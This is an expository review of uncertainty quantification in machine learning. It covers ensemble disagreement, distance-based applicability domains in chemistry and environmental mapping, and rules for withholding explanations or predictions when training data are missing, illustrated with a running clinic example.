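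In a companion study, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often each increase in training set size lowered the measured uncertainty and how often each increase in network size raised it. The table gives the percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Method | More data lowered it | Larger network raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 42 | 15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77 | 12 |
| Conflictual ensemble | 98 | 100 |

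On handwritten digits, more data always lowered the uncertainty of deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but a larger network never raised it.

Fellaji and colleagues argue that the methods are at fault, not the entropy formula. They prove that if the average covered all weight settings with the right probabilities, more data would never raise epistemic uncertainty on average. The proof assumes that the labels are independent once the weights are known. Young describes a case without that independence, where more data from the familiar region raises epistemic uncertainty about the unfamiliar region.

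The proposed remedy, the conflictual ensemble, has one network for each of the ten classes, and each network trains as if every 20 real examples came with one fake example of its own class. Where no data outweighs these small biases, the networks disagree. Averaged over all the sizes tested, epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.10 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.51, while accuracy stayed at 62 percent. The score for detecting unfamiliar images, for which 50 percent is chance, rose from 69 to 74 percent, but for networks trained on handwritten digits it fell from 88 to 86 percent. The remedy therefore brings the measure much closer to its theoretical behavior, but the practical gain is smaller and less consistent. The tests covered only small networks with two hidden layers.

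Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that larger networks disagree less because averaging hides the disagreement. Suppose that each model is equally likely to give patient C a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The standard deviation between single models is 0.4. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of 16 such models, the standard deviation between members drops to 0.1, and with 1,600 models per member it drops to 0.01. All the members then give roughly 0.5, and the formula treats patient C like patient B because it measures only the disagreement between members, not the disagreement that remains among the models inside each member.

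Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He divided them into groups of up to 12 and treated each group's average prediction as one member of an ensemble. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less and became worse at detecting house numbers. The loss was modest, but large enough to erase the best methods' advantage over simple baselines. Disagreement between groups of random forests shrank in the same way.

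He hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. This has some theoretical support. Under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, so an ensemble of them would never disagree. Kirsch also found that ensembles of wider networks disagreed less about handwritten digits and were just as accurate. Yet those wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so lower disagreement does not always make the measure less useful.

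If a wide network still contains this disagreement, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch searched a single wide digit-recognition network for parts that were accurate on their own and as different from each other as possible, and extracted ten sub-networks. These disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But the sub-networks were worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images, and a similar technique gave mixed results on larger vision models. Kirsch accepts that implicit averaging has not been proven to be the cause.

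### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

Even with an ideal collection of models, the formula is open to dispute. Suppose the clinic knows nothing about patient C, so every probability of cancer from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues calculate a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which the formula classes 0.72 as aleatoric and 0.28 as epistemic. If the clinic learns that the probability is either 0 or 1, it knows more, yet the epistemic part rises to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures divergence between predictions, not ignorance. A system that reported missing training only when the epistemic part exceeded 0.5 bits would therefore report nothing when the clinic was completely ignorant.

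They also object to calculating aleatoric uncertainty by subtracting epistemic uncertainty from the total. Before any learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, the aleatoric part is then zero, however noisy the outcome is. The aleatoric figure is therefore at best a lower bound on the true noise while the model is still learning. In their experiments with ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, it fell as the training set grew, though the noise in the images had not changed.

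The split also depended heavily on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Both kinds of uncertainty rose in a deep ensemble. In a Laplace approximation, which samples weights from around a single trained network, almost all of the increase was epistemic. If both systems reported missing training whenever epistemic uncertainty passed a threshold, a user could get that report from one but not the other, for the same image and the same training data.

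*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the entropy difference as an estimate of how far uncertainty would fall if the model received unlimited new data, and finds that the estimate is often poor. To make it, the model in effect has to simulate the new data, which it does badly when it has learned from few examples. Some earlier results on small datasets suggest that it would have been more accurate to assume all the uncertainty was reducible.

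Yet the measure has done better than total entropy at choosing which examples to label next. According to the paper, this is because it better predicts how much the next example will change the model's parameters, and a developer choosing examples one batch at a time cares mostly about the short run. Success at this task does not show that a doctor can use the measure to judge how much the clinic's model has left to learn about patient C.

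The paper instead starts from the decision that someone has to make and defines uncertainty as the loss they should expect from their best available action. This gives variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is the logarithmic penalty that developers commonly use to train classifiers. The reducible part is how much they should expect that loss to fall after collecting data in a specified way. For patient C, the clinic would get one figure for recruiting more women over 50 and another for recruiting women in their twenties, which is closer to what a report of missing training needs.

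Kirsch still defends the entropy difference, and considers its theoretical and empirical support strong as long as training on new data updates the model roughly as Bayes' rule would. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the entropy-based approach arguably the most common, while acknowledging the criticism from Wimmer and colleagues. In June 2026, Young proved that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the entropy difference and the part that more training data would remove. In the two-region problem, all of the uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition and none of it is under the second.

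Despite this, the standard methods are still in use. Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 lecture notes teach ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but they also show pictures of clothing for which a network trained on digits, using Monte Carlo dropout, has very low entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* advises users to check a model against outside evidence before trusting its uncertainty. The clinic could do this with its existing records by training on women aged 70 and under and checking whether epistemic uncertainty rises for older women. A random forest would fail this test because every tree would treat a woman of 75 as if she were 70.

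## Measuring distance from the training data

The clinic's random forest can't distinguish a woman of 25 from a woman of 50, but anyone who checked the ages in the records would notice the gap. Distance measures automate that check by comparing a new input with the training examples, so they can reveal a gap even when all the models agree.

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training example. Years and marker points are different units, so the clinic would first divide each feature by its standard deviation. For ages spread evenly between 50 and 75, the standard deviation is about 7 years. Patient C is 25 years younger than the nearest woman with her marker level, or about 3.6 standard deviations. Patients A and B both have many neighbours much closer than that. Distance alone can't separate A from B, because it ignores whether the neighbours' labels agree, but a report of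 missing training mainly has to identify C.

### Distance to class centroids

Raw pixels are poor material for this comparison. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values without changing what the picture shows. Researchers therefore usually compare feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input just before it chooses a class. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, summarise each class c by a centroid e_c, a running average of the feature vectors of its training examples. An input x then gets one value per class:

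K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ).

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a matrix the network learns for class c, n is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and σ is a length scale that sets how quickly K falls with distance. K is a radial basis function, so it depends only on the distance from a centre. The network predicts the class with the highest K, and the lower that K is, the more uncertain the prediction. The software library *probly* (2026) sets σ to 0.1. A typical gap of 0.1 per coordinate then gives exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and a gap of 0.3 gives exp(−4.5), or 0.01.

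Unlike an ordinary classifier's probabilities, the K values don't have to add up to 1. All of them can be close to zero, which means no class fits.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested their network on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. Its uncertainty was low on the crescents and high everywhere else. A deep ensemble's uncertainty was high only along the boundary between the classes, and stayed low even far from any data. The single network also matched or beat ensembles at detecting that photographs of house numbers did not come from CIFAR-10.

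But the highest K does not cleanly separate patient B from patient C. Half of patient B's neighbours had cancer, and training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so her ideal K is 0.5 for both classes. A moderately unfamiliar patient might get 0.5 for cancer and almost nothing for health. The highest K is 0.5 in both cases, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues, who tested this measure in their work on explanations, take 1 divided by the highest K as the epistemic uncertainty and calculate the aleatoric uncertainty from the relative distances to all the centroids. Patient B would still get an epistemic uncertainty of 2, above the minimum of 1, so some of the uncertainty caused by class overlap would be counted as a lack of knowledge.

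A more serious problem is that nothing in the training so far makes the network place unfamiliar inputs far from the centroids. The clinic's network could do well on every woman in the records by using the marker alone. Patient C's feature vector would then be identical to that of a 60-year-old with a marker of 90, and her K would be just as high. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. To prevent it, they add a penalty to the training loss,

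λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²,

where the gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the sum of the K values changes when the input changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the sum changes too much and also when it changes too little. A version that discouraged only excessive change did much worse on the crescents.

They call their explanation of why the penalty works "speculative", because the penalty has no influence in directions perpendicular to the gradient. If K already varies enough with the marker, the clinic's network can continue to ignore age.

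The method is also hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tried it with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, and at first could not get a model of reasonable quality. The paper attributes the trouble to the gradient penalty and reports better results after replacing it.

Density measures fit a probability distribution to the same feature vectors and treat an input as unfamiliar when the density around it is low. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a popular version, fits a separate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to each class. The density gives the epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the network's class probabilities gives the aleatoric uncertainty, so patients B and C can get different readings from a single network. In the 2022 comparison, this method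 scored 90 percent at detecting house numbers, compared with 83 percent for an ensemble. Valdenegro-Toro rates the epistemic uncertainty from both the centroid and density methods as high-quality. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), however, cites evidence that such readings depend on the architecture and training choices.

### Evidential nearest neighbours

Another approach keeps the individual training examples and treats each nearby one as evidence. It relies on the theory of belief functions, which *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) uses to choose which examples to label next. Unlike a probability, which has to be divided among single classes, the theory can also assign belief to a set of classes when the evidence suggests that the answer is one of them but not which one.

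If a neighbour at distance d belongs to class y, then, as *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) sets out the method, it contributes

belief in y = α e^(−γd²),

belief in the full set of classes = 1 − α e^(−γd²),

where α and γ are settings. A close neighbour puts most of its belief on its own class, while a distant one leaves nearly all of it on the full set. Epistemic uncertainty is then the non-specificity,

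N = Σ m(A) log₂|A|,

where m(A) is the belief on a set A and |A| is the number of classes in that set. Belief in a single class adds nothing, because log₂ 1 is 0.

Suppose the clinic distinguished three classes: healthy, benign tumour and cancer. A patient's only neighbour is a distant woman with cancer, which leaves a belief of 0.2 on cancer and 0.8 on the full set. The non-specificity is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × log₂ 3, or about 1.27 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Converting these beliefs into probabilities by sharing the 0.8 equally among the three classes would give cancer 0.47 and the other two 0.27 each, and those figures alone would no longer show the lack of evidence.

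Dempster's rule combines the beliefs from several neighbours. It multiplies them pair by pair, assigns each product to the classes that the two sets share, discards the products where they share none, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the table, there are again two classes, and each patient has two neighbours. The close neighbours of A and B each assign 0.9 to their own class, while the distant neighbours of C each assign only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty with discord, which is the degree of conflict between the neighbours.

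| Patient | Neighbours | Non-specificity (bits) | Discord (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two close, both with cancer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | two close, one with cancer | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | two distant, both with cancer | 0.81 | 0.14 |

A report of missing training needs this separation, which can be calculated from the records without relying on disagreement between models. But the result depends on the number of neighbours. If patient C had ten equally distant neighbours with cancer, her non-specificity would fall from 0.81 to 0.35, even though all of them would be at least 25 years older than she is. Dempster's rule treats the ten women as independent evidence, although they all leave the same question open. For sources that are not independent, Hoarau and colleagues offer averaging the beliefs as an option, which would keep her non-specificity at 0.9 however many such women the clinic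 added.

They also point out that non-specificity can be high because the labels themselves are uncertain. If pathologists had recorded "cancer or benign, unclear" for many women close to a new patient, the measure would rise even though the records contained plenty of similar cases. The clinic would need better labels for those women, but a message about too little data would lead it to look for more cases instead.

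### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have reported such gaps to users for two decades. Quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators can use them in place of some laboratory tests. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five kinds of information that should accompany a model, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, explained in a note that these models simplify, so they can make reliable predictions only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

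A valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds a check of each chemical against the model's domain. An assessor should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. If the substance is near the edge, the assessor has to weigh other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. The OECD also encourages developers to build software that reports how the chemical relates to the domain with each prediction.

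One OECD warning comes very close to a report of missing training. Some models search a molecule for fragments that they associate with harm and predict no effect when they find none. The OECD cautions that this result may be due to "lack of knowledge by the model", which may never have learned about the relevant fragments.

Not all models comply. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, a 2025 survey of models that predict disruption of thyroid hormones, found that 32 of them, about 37 percent, had no explicit domain. Developers who define one can choose from many methods; the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers eleven. One method, the bounding box, accepts any input whose features all lie within the ranges in the training data. It would reject patient C, but it would accept a woman whose age fell in the middle of a large gap in the data,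 for instance if the clinic had no records between the ages of 58 and 66.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid that mistake. For molecules, they often use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules contain 30 distinct fragments between them and share 12, their similarity is 0.4.

The choice of cut-off strongly affects how many predictions come with a warning. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes 18,992 computer-generated molecules that a model rated more than 99 percent likely to have a smell. At a cut-off of about 0.25, which came from the training data, 93 percent of them were inside the domain. At 0.40, 56 percent were. Changing the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.40 could therefore add a warning to more than a third of these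 confident predictions.

The result also depends on which features are compared. *QSAR-Guided Virtual Screening and Molecular Dynamics Reveal Olaparib as a Repurposing Lead* checks each molecule twice, first by shared fragments and then by distance between vectors from a neural network. It has a separate category for molecules that pass only the second check.

Recent tests of whether the domain predicts errors have had mixed results. *ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the training set. The average score for separating toxic from harmless molecules (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. For one hormone receptor it rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for a standard mutation test it hardly changed.

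*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found almost no trend for PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals. The scores for the four quarters were 0.74, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.76. This is weaker evidence against distance than it looks, because the test design had already removed each molecule's closest relatives from the training data. Only 26 percent of 20,793 other PFAS had an average similarity of at least 0.4 to their five nearest training molecules, so the test included few of the kinds of molecules for which a warning would matter most.

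The model in *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* explained 64 percent of the variation among test molecules inside the domain and 16 percent outside it. This looks like much stronger support, but four of the 13 molecules outside were there only because the model's errors on them were unusually large, which guarantees some of the difference. That criterion also can't be applied to a new chemical, because nobody knows its true value yet.

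### The area of applicability on environmental maps

Ecologists often measure something at a few hundred places, train a model on satellite and climate data for those places, and predict it for a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, mention a world map of soil nematodes that includes central Africa and north-east Asia, where its makers had no samples. World maps like this one often leave out Antarctica because experts know the models don't apply there. Other places that the training data doesn't cover are harder to spot, because each variable can have an ordinary value there even when the combination of values is new.

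Meyer and Pebesma's remedy, which a journal published in 2021, gives every point on the map a dissimilarity index. The program

1. subtracts each variable's mean in the training data and divides by its standard deviation,
2. multiplies each variable by its importance in the trained model,
3. finds the distance d from the new point to the nearest training point, and
4. divides d by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

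In their illustration, the new point is 2.46 from the nearest training point, and training points are 2.29 apart on average, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29, or 1.07. An index of 0 means the model trained on an identical point. An index above 1 means the new point is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold back one part of the data, called a fold, and test a model trained on the rest. Each training point gets its own index, based on its distance to the nearest training point outside its fold. The 2020 version set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. The current rule, given in *waywiser* (2023), is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2,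 or 0.6. Points with an index above the threshold lie outside the area of applicability, and the published map can cover them with a colour, as Meyer and Pebesma did with pink.

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on an artificial variable for Europe whose true value they knew everywhere. With 50 random sampling sites, cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, whereas the disagreement between the forest's trees followed a quite different pattern from the errors. They note that this was a favourable case, because the climate variables fully determined the outcome. Where the variables predict poorly, missing coverage explains less of the error.

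The area is where the error measured in cross-validation should apply on average, so it changes with how developers test the model. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 sampling points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds put near-identical neighbours in both training and test data, which gave an error of 0.021 and a small area. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area. Both estimates were about right within their own areas, where the true errors were 0.024 and 0.043. A pink patch can therefore mark a place where the model is less accurate than stated but its predictions are still informative.

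In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) ran a similar test with forest biomass in the Amazon. When the model had to predict for a new region, every form of cross-validation they tried made it look more accurate than it was. Restricting the comparison to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

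The method is in regular use. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies it to the whole Carpathian range on a 100-metre grid, to find where a model trained in one part of the mountains might work. *STeMP* (2026), a reporting protocol for such models, includes the question of which area a map's accuracy figure applies to.

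### Where distance misleads

The area of applicability would fail to flag patient C, because the clinic's model ignores age. Age has zero importance, so step 2 multiplies every age by zero, and her index is then almost zero because many women have a marker close to 90. If age and marker counted equally, her index would be 2, far above any likely threshold, because her nearest neighbour would be 3.6 away and the average distance between two women in the records would be about 1.8. The model learned to ignore age from records that included no young women, so weighting by importance hides their absence.

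Weighting still usually helps. In the European simulation, removing it lowered the correlation with the true error from 0.71 to 0.62. Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights before any modelling. That would be safer for the clinic, since a doctor would know that age matters in breast cancer.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two features, only one of which affects the label. Both are normally within a few units of zero, but a new input has a value of 1,000 for the irrelevant feature. A doctor would want a warning if that feature were a medical measurement, but the model would be right to ignore the temperature on a distant planet. Someone has to decide which features deserve attention, because the training data doesn't determine this.

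Rescaling a variable can change the distances even when it doesn't change the predictions. A random forest makes the same predictions whether a variable is in its original units or in logarithms, but Meyer and Pebesma note that the area of applicability would change a lot.

Adding features makes gaps harder to detect. If the clinic recorded 200 independent, roughly bell-shaped features in standard units, the squared distance between two randomly chosen women would average 400, with a standard deviation of 40. Patient C's age gap adds only about 13 to her squared distance from the nearest women, too little to stand out from the ordinary variation. Weighting reduces the problem by making unimportant features count less toward the distance. However, Meyer and Pebesma concede that it lacks a formal statistical justification, and in this case it would also make age count less.

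Distance from the training data can be misleading when it is measured with learned features. Many mapmakers now use embeddings, which are precomputed vectors that a large network produces from satellite images. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found that a typical dimension of one such embedding was associated with 12 of 20 groups of land-cover concepts. If one dimension represents forest in the training region and irrigated cropland elsewhere, that cropland can appear close to the forest in the training data.

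Benson and colleagues rewrote each embedding as a much longer vector with only a few non-zero entries, then tested how well distance ranked a model's errors in 88 held-out regions or climates. For tree height, the new vectors ranked the errors better in 77 of the 88 cases with one embedding and 75 with another. They were no real help for elevation. With one of the embeddings, a random set of directions did as well as the learned one, so the gain apparently came from having few non-zero entries and not from better concepts. The researchers consider the method a research idea rather than a ready tool.

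A single odd record can also hide a gap in the training data. If the clinic's data included one 26-year-old with a marker of 88, patient C would have a very close neighbour, and her distance would no longer reveal the gap, even though one woman is hardly enough to establish a cut-off for her age group. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training points within the threshold distance (one, for patient C).

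No distance measure can detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome. Suppose a new medicine raises the marker in healthy women. A 60-year-old who takes it and has a marker of 90 is identical to patient A in the records, so her distance is zero, but the old relationship between marker and cancer no longer holds for her. Benson and colleagues point out that detecting such a change requires labels from the new setting.

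The opposite error is to warn about a correct prediction, as would happen with patient C if the flat rule held at every age. In an example from Meyer and Pebesma, the index keeps rising beyond the last training point but the error does not grow in the same way, because the true curve stays near the model's prediction. They would still exclude those predictions because nobody could have known in advance that the pattern would continue. That is reasonable for a map that will guide conservation, where someone can be sent to take samples instead. For patient C, a message that only described the gap in the records would be true whichever rule was right.

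## When to withhold an explanation and report missing training

Disagreement between models and distance from the training data each give the clinic a number for every patient. The clinic then needs a rule to decide whether the doctor sees the prediction with an ordinary explanation, the prediction with a report of missing training, or no prediction at all.

### A procedure with two thresholds

Zhu and colleagues' scheme reports missing training whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the user gets a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution otherwise.

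The check for epistemic uncertainty comes first because estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are unreliable where data are scarce. With the evidential nearest-neighbour method, patient C's discord was only 0.14 bits. It would rise only to 0.18 bits if her two distant neighbours had opposite diagnoses, because weak evidence can't produce much conflict. A system that checked aleatoric uncertainty first would treat her like patient A and show her doctor an attribution.

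The choice between the other two explanations depends on how close the classes are. Patient B has many neighbours with the opposite diagnosis, so a counterfactual can describe a woman almost identical to her, but her attribution is sensitive to small changes. In the clinic's formula, one extra point on the marker changes its score by about 0.025 for patient B but by less than 0.002 for patient A.

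Zhu and colleagues tested this reasoning on ten small public datasets of 150 to about 600 samples each. Their model predicted the most common class among the seven nearest training examples. They measured uncertainty mainly with evidential nearest neighbours, distances to class centroids, and the entropy formula applied to a random forest.

For each test sample, the counterfactual was the nearest training example whose label differed from the prediction. Over 100 random splits of the data, samples with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have closer counterfactuals. With the evidential method, the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance was between −0.45 and −0.89 on all ten datasets. With the random forest, it was negative on eight datasets but positive on Glass (0.15) and on Ionosphere, a set of radar signals (0.30).

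The strong evidential results almost follow from the definitions. Discord is high when a sample's close neighbours have conflicting labels, so at least one neighbour's label differs from the prediction, and that neighbour can serve as the counterfactual. The forest gives a more independent test, and its results are weaker. A close counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it, because Zhu and colleagues treated every feature as changeable. If the nearest healthy woman to patient B is 58, for example, the counterfactual would require patient B to be two years younger.

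### What rejecting 30 percent of inputs changed

To measure the stability of SHAP, Zhu and colleagues calculated

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the maximum runs over 30 random points x′ within a distance of 0.1. A high L means that a small step can change the attribution a lot. They expected L to rise with aleatoric uncertainty, and calculated the correlation twice, once on all the test samples and once without the 30 percent that had the highest epistemic uncertainty. The main text gives 100 runs for all the correlations, but according to the appendix the SHAP results come from only five, because SHAP takes so much computation.

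On Wine, a dataset of 178 wines from three grape varieties, rejection raised the evidential method's correlation from −0.31 to 0.52. This is probably because isolated wines had unstable attributions but low discord, as patient C would, and reversed the pattern until they were rejected. On Breast Cancer, however, rejection lowered the random forest's correlation from 0.36 to 0.07. The table shows the number of datasets on which rejection raised or lowered the correlation.

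| Uncertainty measure | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential nearest neighbours | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance to centroids | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Random forest | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The forest may do badly because disagreement among its trees reflects uncertainty in the forest's own predictions, while the explanations are for a nearest-neighbour model. Even the good results support only part of the procedure. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty predicts stability better once the most epistemically uncertain inputs are removed, but they don't compare the rejected attributions with the remaining ones.

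The evidence for the report of missing training itself is much weaker. It consists of rejection curves for Glass and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the most uncertain test case from each. A rejection curve plots the share of explanations the system withholds at each threshold. That share has to fall as the threshold rises, whether or not the withheld explanations are good.

The Glass case is the outlier whose SHAP scores pointed to barium and refractive index. For MNIST, Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on 2,000 of the 60,000 training images so that it wouldn't be too accurate for the demonstration. They judged that the counterfactual for its most uncertain test image offered the user no meaningful insight. A bad explanation in such an extreme case makes it plausible to withhold explanations when uncertainty is high, but any practical threshold would have to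 separate much less obvious cases.

### Are attributions less stable where uncertainty is high?

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Georgii Mikriukov, Grégoire Montavon and Marina Höhne published in March 2026, tests this on larger datasets. Their main aim was to save computation. LIME may run a model 5,000 times to explain one prediction, while 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout are enough to estimate its uncertainty. If the system skips half the explanations, it uses 50/5,000 + 0.5, or 51 percent, of the computation needed to explain every prediction.

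The main datasets were Wine Quality (6,497 wines rated good or poor, unrelated to Wine), Dry Bean (13,611 beans of seven varieties) and Rice (3,810 grains of two varieties). Mikriukov and colleagues added random noise to an input, ranked its features by the size of their scores before and after, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs of features),

where C counts the pairs that kept their order and D the pairs that swapped. They called an explanation stable if τ was at least 0.7. Wine Quality has 11 features, which make 55 pairs, so a stable explanation can have up to eight swaps.

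They then used SHAP to explain a random forest's predictions for 500 test inputs at each of ten noise levels, and withheld the half of the explanations where the trees disagreed most. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were stable. The study reports the figures for the explanations shown, and the others can be calculated from its precision and recall.

| Dataset | All explanations | Half shown | Half withheld |
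|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 64 | 73.5 | 55 |
| Dry Bean | 81 | 99.6 | 63 |
| Rice | 88 | 100 | 75 |

On Rice, every explanation shown was stable, but so were three-quarters of those withheld. This hardly matters if the goal is to save computing time. It matters more if the system tells users that it withheld an explanation because the explanation would have been unreliable, since on Rice that reason would be wrong three times out of four.

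Part of the separation may come from the noise, which raises the uncertainty and disturbs the ranking at the same time. A test that pools ten noise levels therefore partly separates very noisy inputs from less noisy ones. In a better-controlled test, Mikriukov and colleagues compared groups of 50 inputs with low, medium and high uncertainty at the same noise level. The high-uncertainty group had clearly the least stable attributions on all three datasets, which is good evidence that the link between uncertainty and unstable attributions is real.

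They also tested whether attributions identify features that the model really uses. When they replaced an input's highest-ranked features with typical values, the prediction changed much more for inputs with low uncertainty. But the contributions to a prediction near 50 percent may all be small, so replacing even the right features would barely change it. Replacing random features in the same inputs would have been a useful comparison.

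Another experiment added meaningless random features to the data and retrained the models. Attributions for high-uncertainty inputs assigned a larger share of importance to these features. This could be a fault in the models rather than the attributions, because if a model relies on a meaningless feature, an accurate attribution will show that.

Kendall's tau also ignores the size of the scores. If every score shrank to a tenth, the ranking would stay the same and τ would still be 1. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a milder version of this when it grouped numerical features into ranges. SHAP scores moved by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, yet the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Zhu and colleagues' measure would detect such changes.

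Neither measure would flag patient C. The clinic's formula ignores age, so an extra point on her marker changes her attribution as little as it changes patient A's. Her attribution is stable even though the records contain nobody like her. Instability is a good reason to withhold some attributions, but a report of missing training can be correct even when the attribution is stable.

### When uncertainty barely varies

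Withholding explanations helped least on the Wine Quality dataset, probably because epistemic uncertainty varied so little there. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the uncertainty by its mean. For the random forest, the ratio was 0.50 on Wine Quality, 1.57 on Dry Bean and 1.44 on Rice. They attribute the low ratio on Wine Quality to noise in the data, since the quality ratings are subjective.

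When uncertainty varies little between inputs, ranking them by estimated uncertainty is unreliable. Suppose two wines have true uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.09, and each estimate can be off by 0.02. Either wine is then almost equally likely to get the higher estimate. If the true values were 0.01 and 0.09, the same errors could not reverse the order. When the values are nearly equal, a system that always withholds explanations for the most uncertain half of inputs will choose that half more or less at random.

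Withholding explanations when uncertainty is high can slightly lower the average stability of those that remain. With a neural network and LIME on Wine Quality, average stability was 0.747 for all explanations and 0.725 for the half with the lowest uncertainty. Mikriukov and colleagues call these figures near-constant, which is fair because individual explanations had a standard deviation of about 0.11. Still, users would have lost half of their explanations with no gain in stability. On Dry Bean and Rice, keeping only the half with the lowest uncertainty raised average stability from 0.635 to 0.692 and from 0.751 to 0.811, respectively.

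A model can lack data even if its uncertainty varies little between patients. A clinic with only 30 records might measure high uncertainty for every patient. It would be right to say that its model lacks data, but this message wouldn't help a doctor decide which predictions to doubt. The clinic should report the lack of data in the model's documentation instead, or stop using the model.

### What people think of the explanations

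Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to which explanations people find convincing. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) asked people who knew football to rate 1,050 SHAP explanations of a model's estimates of the chance that a shot would become a goal. Five people rated each explanation.

The researchers then checked how often different rules ranked a well-rated explanation above a badly rated one, where chance is 0.5. A rule that ranks explanations lower for shots far from the training data scored 0.39, and one that ranks them lower when the prediction has low confidence scored 0.46. A classifier trained on the ratings scored 0.64. The 0.39 suggests that explanations of unfamiliar shots tended to get slightly better ratings. Perhaps unusual shots are easy to explain, such as a shot from the halfway line, where the explanation is the distance.

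On a synthetic breast cancer dataset with simulated ratings, the distance rule did better, with 0.61 against 0.67 for the trained classifier. Stradiotti and colleagues didn't test disagreement between models, so their results don't cover every measure of epistemic uncertainty. People who rate an explanation also can't see whether the training data support it. Patient C's doctor might find it convincing that a marker of 90 means cancer, which is a good reason to warn her.

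### Withholding the prediction as well

Under Zhu and colleagues' procedure, patient C's doctor would still see the prediction of cancer, with the message instead of an explanation. A system with a reject option can withhold the prediction too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which would apply to patient B, from novelty rejection, which would apply to patient C. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) mentions a healthcare system that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data, which is almost exactly what patient C needs.

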